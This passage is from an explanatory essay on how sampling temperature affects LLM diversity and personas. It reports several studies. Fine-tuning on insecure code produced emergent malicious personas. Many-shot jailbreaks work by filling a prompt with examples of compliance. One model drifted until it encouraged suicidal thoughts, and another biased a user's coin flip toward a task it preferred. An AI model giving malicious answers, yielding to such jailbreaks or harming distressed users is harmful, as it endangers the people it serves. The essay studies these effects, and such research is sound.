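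The effect of temperature also depends on the prompt's format. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that higher temperatures reliably increased diversity, but by much less when the prompt used the full chat template (the special markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply). The same model's output varied more with a short plain instruction. This fits the result with the Python interpreter. A likely reason is that the template identifies the speaker as the assistant, so temperature mostly changes what the assistant says and rarely who is speaking.

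These gains contradict the claim in the online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* that preference training makes the temperature setting useless because the distribution is the same at all temperatures. The claim is nearly true of GPT-4o's random choices, but temperature still has some effect on longer answers, especially outside the chat template.

### Other ways to restore variety

Changing the prompt can sometimes recover lost answers when changing the temperature can't. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several responses and the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Models asked directly to name a US state kept answering California or Texas, but the probabilities they gave under verbalized sampling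 came close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o described distributions more accurately than it sampled from them. Its average error on five random-choice tasks was 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. The model still contained information about the alternatives, even though the probabilities of its individual answers hardly reflected it.

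The stated probabilities may not be the useful part of verbalized sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all possible answers worked at least as well as the original verbalized sampling prompt on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

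Developers can also change the training objective, which usually gives every token the same weight. Verine and colleagues tested objectives that give more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. One of these, c-Div, gives a token with a probability of 1% almost five times as much weight as one with a probability of 50%. An older objective, GOLD, gives more weight to likely tokens. The table shows the results for a small model, OLMo 1B, trained to write stories and sampled at T = 1.

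| Training objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |

The last objective, λ-PR, increased recall by about 40% with almost no loss of precision. Raising the ordinary model's temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 1.8 improved its recall little or not at all before recall fell. Temperature worked better on a set of simple programming problems, where the ordinary model at T = 1.6 had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.47, close to c-Div's 0.21 and 0.50 at T = 1. The new objectives were also less stable in training.

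Other methods act during post-training. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) lists several, including DARLING, which adds a reward for variety, and DivPO, which trains a model to prefer rare but good answers.

Skobelev and colleagues took a simpler approach and fine-tuned four small post-trained models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, except in one model. With enough training data, this ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, the similarity of the models' solutions initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. Where the ratio was below 1, the solutions were already more varied than people's, so a higher temperature would have moved them further from the human level.

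### Misaligned personas that appear in some samples

Post-training can also add a persona that appears only occasionally. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, it may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Usually only some of the model's answers are malicious, so the proportion could depend on the temperature.

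Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code or bad medical advice. They asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and sampled at least 800 responses per model at T = 1. They used another model to judge whether each response was coherent and misaligned. They trained some of the models with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights. The LoRA rank sets how complex a change these weights can make.

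| Training data | Weights trained | Misaligned responses at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | All | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | All | 22.1% |

For comparison, Drake and Eberstadt cite the original study of insecure code by Betley and colleagues, which found rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for a version of Qwen specialised in code. Training on bad medical advice had nearly the same effect on Qwen's base model (21.3%) as on the post-trained one, so a model doesn't have to be an assistant first to take on the misaligned persona.

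The misaligned answers also appear to have a common source inside the model. Drake and Eberstadt identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones. Removing this pattern cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. They could already detect the pattern before post-training. The harmful examples therefore seem to strengthen a persona that the model could already represent, which changes the model's probabilities rather than how the software samples from them.

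No published study appears to have measured how the rate of misaligned answers changes across a range of temperatures. The mixture in section 2 doesn't give a simple prediction of whether the rate would rise or fall, because that depends on how predictable the persona's wording is. Greedy decoding would be a crude test because it gives only one fixed answer to each question. With eight questions, the measured rate could only be a multiple of 12.5%, so a rate of 0% wouldn't show that the persona had gone.

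At high temperatures, the measured rate of misalignment would depend on how researchers count incoherent answers. Drake and Eberstadt calculate the misaligned share of all answers, while Betley and colleagues calculate the share of coherent answers only. Suppose that nearly all answers are coherent at first and 5% of those are misaligned. If raising the temperature makes half of all answers incoherent and 8% of the coherent ones misaligned, the rate rises from 5% to 8% among coherent answers but falls from about 5% to 4% among all answers. Betley and colleagues would then report that a higher temperature brings out the misaligned persona, while Drake and Eberstadt would report that it suppresses it.

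## What the findings mean for the simulator account

Many of the experiments described so far found that temperature hardly changed a model's apparent personality. Such results may seem to count against the simulator account, because of an argument with three premises:

1. A language model holds a probability distribution over personas.
2. Sampling a text draws a persona from that distribution.
3. The temperature affects each persona's chance of appearing.

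The three premises imply that changing the temperature should bring out different personas. If the same persona appears at every temperature, one of the premises seems to be false. But only the first two come from the simulator account. The third is about the sampling software, and we can't infer from it how large the effect should be.

### Evidence for a distribution over personas

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, develop the first premise in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Their formal version treats post-training as an update to the base model's probability distribution over many possible versions of the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training example raises the weight of the versions that would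 have given the reply it contains and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so both chance and the context of a conversation can affect which version appears.

Much of the evidence for the simulator account concerns how training a model on one behaviour changes others. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may go on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states. This makes sense if the training made the model more likely to simulate 19th-century writers, who would have used the old names and counted 38 states. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

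Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for personas in the internal activity of three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles and to answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They then averaged the activity for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default persona was only 3% of the way in from the consultant end. On the other leading directions, it was between 27% and 50% of the way in from the edge.

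Lu and colleagues found nearly identical directions in the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B. This suggests that the model could already represent the differences between characters before post-training. But the base model was processing answers that the post-trained model had written, so the result doesn't show how often the base model would produce each character itself. The 275 roles also came from prompts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models can represent many personas than that several personas have a substantial probability under the same prompt. Temperature would have a visible effect only if several did.

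### Evidence that sampling draws a persona

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) connects the second premise to chance. It argues that a chatbot plays a set of possible characters at once because its sampling is random, and that each sampled continuation commits the conversation to one branch of a tree of possibilities. Taken literally, this would mean that a chatbot has only one character under greedy decoding (T = 0). But the model computes its probabilities before the software picks a token, so the alternatives are still there, and a researcher with access to the probabilities could read them.

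Most of the questionnaire studies can't test the second premise, because they put each item in its own prompt, which made every answer a new draw. Drake and Eberstadt provide better evidence. They trained misaligned models and asked each one the same eight questions many times at T = 1. If the question alone had determined whether an answer was misaligned, as under greedy decoding (see section 7), the overall rate would have been a multiple of 12.5%, given equal numbers of answers per question. Two of the actual rates were 5.1% and 10.4%, so the same prompt must have produced both aligned and misaligned answers. Chance evidently affected which speaker appeared, though one answer is too short to show that the malicious speaker would have lasted.

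### What would count against the account

A trait score that stays flat as temperature rises is compatible with all three premises, because a distribution can put nearly all its weight on one persona. The flat score is evidence against using temperature to explore personas, as are the findings that output becomes incoherent before it expresses new opinions and that changing the prompt adds more variety than raising the temperature. None of these results shows that the other personas are missing.

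A change in trait scores is equally weak evidence for the simulator account, because temperature can change the score of even a single persona with fixed probabilities.

The simulator account would be weaker if a base model's long texts at T = 1 showed no stable traits beyond what copying could explain, or if training a model on one behaviour never led to other behaviours that go with it in people. Marks and colleagues add that behaviour very unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against their version of the account.

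Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a consistent Assistant and failed. That may be right, but if every strange answer can count as a failed simulation, strange answers can't be used to test the simulator account. The explanation is more convincing for nonsense at high temperature, because we know that the researcher changed the setting that caused it.

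### One robust persona

A rival reading is that post-training leaves the model with a single robust persona, and temperature changes only how that persona words its answers. The attractors that janus described in text-davinci-002 fit this reading, as do the many results in which temperature had little or no effect on default trait scores.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the default persona can affect text that isn't its own. Marks and colleagues wrote part of a user's message in which a coin flip decided the model's task. The model would get a probability problem, one of the tasks it had most preferred in earlier tests, if the coin landed heads, and a request for a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference was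 systematic across 50 variants, whereas the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

At T = 2, odds of 88 to 1 would fall to about 9 to 1. They would approach the base model's even odds only as the temperature grew without limit, so a researcher who raised the temperature would still find that the user's coin favoured the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues don't conclude that only one persona remains. The other characters that the model simulates may have taken on the Assistant's traits. Alternatively, the model may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events go as the Assistant would like.

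The default persona also looks less robust in long conversations. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the Assistant's end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own workings moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their default persona. Most temperature studies used short, fresh prompts, which gave the models little opportunity to drift.

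### Many personas selected by context

On another reading, the model still contains many personas that context can select, but temperature can't select them. The behaviour of post-trained models outside the chat format supports the first claim. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

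A small calculation shows why context can change which persona is more likely, while temperature can't. Suppose that a base model gives a helpful Assistant a weight of 30% and a rude one 70%. Post-training consists of ten examples, each twice as likely to come from the helpful Assistant. Together they multiply the odds in favour of the helpful Assistant by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone then writes a prompt containing ten rude replies, each twice as likely to come from the rude Assistant. For the table, we assume that the two Assistants share no wording and have the same number of equally likely answers.

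| Model and setting | Helpful | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, T = 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Post-trained model, T = 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Post-trained model, T = 2 | 95.4% | 4.6% |
| Post-trained model, T = 1, ten rude replies in the prompt | 30% | 70% |

Raising the temperature takes a root of the odds, which brings them closer to even but never reverses them. Context multiplies the odds, so enough of it can make the rude Assistant the more likely one again. *The Persona Selection Model* explains many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which together are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

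Real post-training uses far more than ten examples. With 100 examples of the same strength, the rude Assistant would practically never appear at any usable temperature. Yet real models sometimes produce other personas by chance, so post-training can't be as thorough as this simple updating would imply. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates a distribution, because it creates some new internal features. But in one study they cite, these made up less than 1% of the total.

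Changing a model's internal activity directly can also bring out other personas. When Lu and colleagues pushed this activity away from the Assistant's end of the axis, the models became more willing to identify as other characters, and a stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Unlike temperature, this method changes the activity from which the model computes its probabilities, so it can make a ghost's whole vocabulary more likely at once without necessarily making nonsense more likely.

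The second half of this reading goes too far, though. An unusual token sampled early becomes part of the context for everything that follows (see section 2), so temperature can select a persona indirectly, although it can't target a particular one as a prompt can. The axis could help measure this effect. If high temperatures bring out other personas, the model's internal activity during coherent replies should lie further from the Assistant's end of the axis.

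### Questionnaire answers without a persona

A more sceptical reading is that questionnaire answers reflect no persona at all. Two findings support this reading. Peereboom and colleagues did not find human traits in models' answers, and the small GPT-2 model chose "very accurate" for nearly every item.

There is also reason to distrust questionnaires in particular, because they rely on self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that it was imitating the way human writers describe their work. A model that agrees with "I am the life of the party" may likewise be giving a plausible answer unrelated to how it behaves in conversation.

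If this reading is right, the studies of default trait scores provide no evidence for or against the simulator account. The account is about the speakers that generated text implies, and a single digit may imply hardly anything about its speaker.

The sceptical reading doesn't fit all the questionnaire evidence, however. The better role-playing models in La Cava and Tagarelli's study matched most of their assigned personality types. Bang and colleagues' simulated respondents gave political answers about as stable as those of real people. Both results depended on prompts that described the person at length, so they show that questionnaire answers can reflect a persona when the prompt supplies one. The sceptical reading remains plausible for models with no assigned persona, especially when each question is asked in a separate prompt.

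### Whether temperature belongs to the persona

Shanahan and colleagues treat the sampling procedure as part of the simulator. We might instead think of temperature as a trait of the speaker, since some people are more spontaneous than others. An experiment in which models try to judge their own temperature helps decide between these views.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At T = 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "low". At T = 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and correctly answered "high". These are illustrative examples, and the model's other judgements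 were not always correct.

Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answers as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone else could have made the same judgement from the same sentence. They compare the model to a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and reports a fever. In their view, a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation.

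Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two GPT models and two Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, crazy or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always judged its temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, and the real temperature made little difference. In a second test, which used only sentences from T = 0.5 or below and T = 1.5 or above, the models did no better than chance. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it.

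The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as "introspection", but the models' mistakes matter more for the simulator account than this disagreement does. A request for a crazy sentence creates a speaker who is eccentric even at T = 0, while a high temperature can make an ordinary speaker look eccentric. The models confused the two because both leave the same kind of evidence in the text, and a researcher who reads a strange answer at T = 1.5 can make the same mistake.

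Comșa and Shanahan point out that a second model could take over a transcript and continue as if it had been the speaker from the start. The transcript would carry over the speaker's opinions and habits but not the temperature, which is a setting of the software that ran the first model. It therefore makes more sense to assign temperature to the sampler rather than to the persona. Its effects can still become part of a persona, since the second model would inherit any odd words that a high temperature had produced.

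In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) considers whether a chatbot's "I" refers to the trained model as an abstract object, the process that runs it on a company's computers, or the model together with one particular conversation. He argues that we don't have to choose, since people can move between these uses, and that none of them identifies a lasting self. But the choice matters for trait scores. The abstract model has no temperature until someone runs it, so a score that changes with temperature can't be a fact about the abstract model alone.

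Shanahan also identifies the chatbot with the whole tree of possible conversations, since a user can always go back and follow another branch. If sampling has no cut-off for unlikely tokens, every temperature above zero allows the same branches and changes only how likely each one is.

### Which setting shows the true character

Even if temperature is a property of the sampler, not the model, one setting might still represent the model more faithfully than the others. The main candidates are T = 1, greedy decoding and the provider's default.

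The argument for sampling at T = 1 is that it reproduces the learned distribution. If the persona selection model is correct, only T = 1 guarantees that each version of the Assistant appears as often as its weight implies, regardless of how it phrases its answers. But a single sample at T = 1 may come from a version with a weight of only 1%, so describing the character takes many samples, and some of those will contain errors that don't belong to any persona.

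Someone's character usually means how they typically behave, not everything they might conceivably do, and greedy decoding is closer to that. When a question has a one-digit answer, greedy decoding gives the model's most likely reply. But in longer text, the persona it produces may not be the most probable one and can depend on phrasing (see section 2).

Users get the provider's default temperature, so someone who wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot is patient with children should test it at that setting. GPT-6 Astra can only be tested at its default. But defaults are a poor basis for comparing models, because they differ. Gemini Pro 1.0 had a default of 1.0, according to Comșa and Shanahan, whereas the Llama and Qwen models in Lee and Wang's survey had a default of 0.8. A provider could also change a chatbot's apparent character by changing the default, without retraining the model.

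T = 1 is the most defensible setting for questions about the model, and the default temperature is the most defensible for questions about the product. Greedy decoding is harder to justify because it doesn't show the learned distribution and usually isn't what users see. If a model divides its probability among several personas, it has no single true character for any setting to show. An accurate description would list the personas and how often each appears at T = 1. If one persona has nearly all the probability, the three settings should show much the same character, apart from differences between that persona's most likely answers and its average ones.
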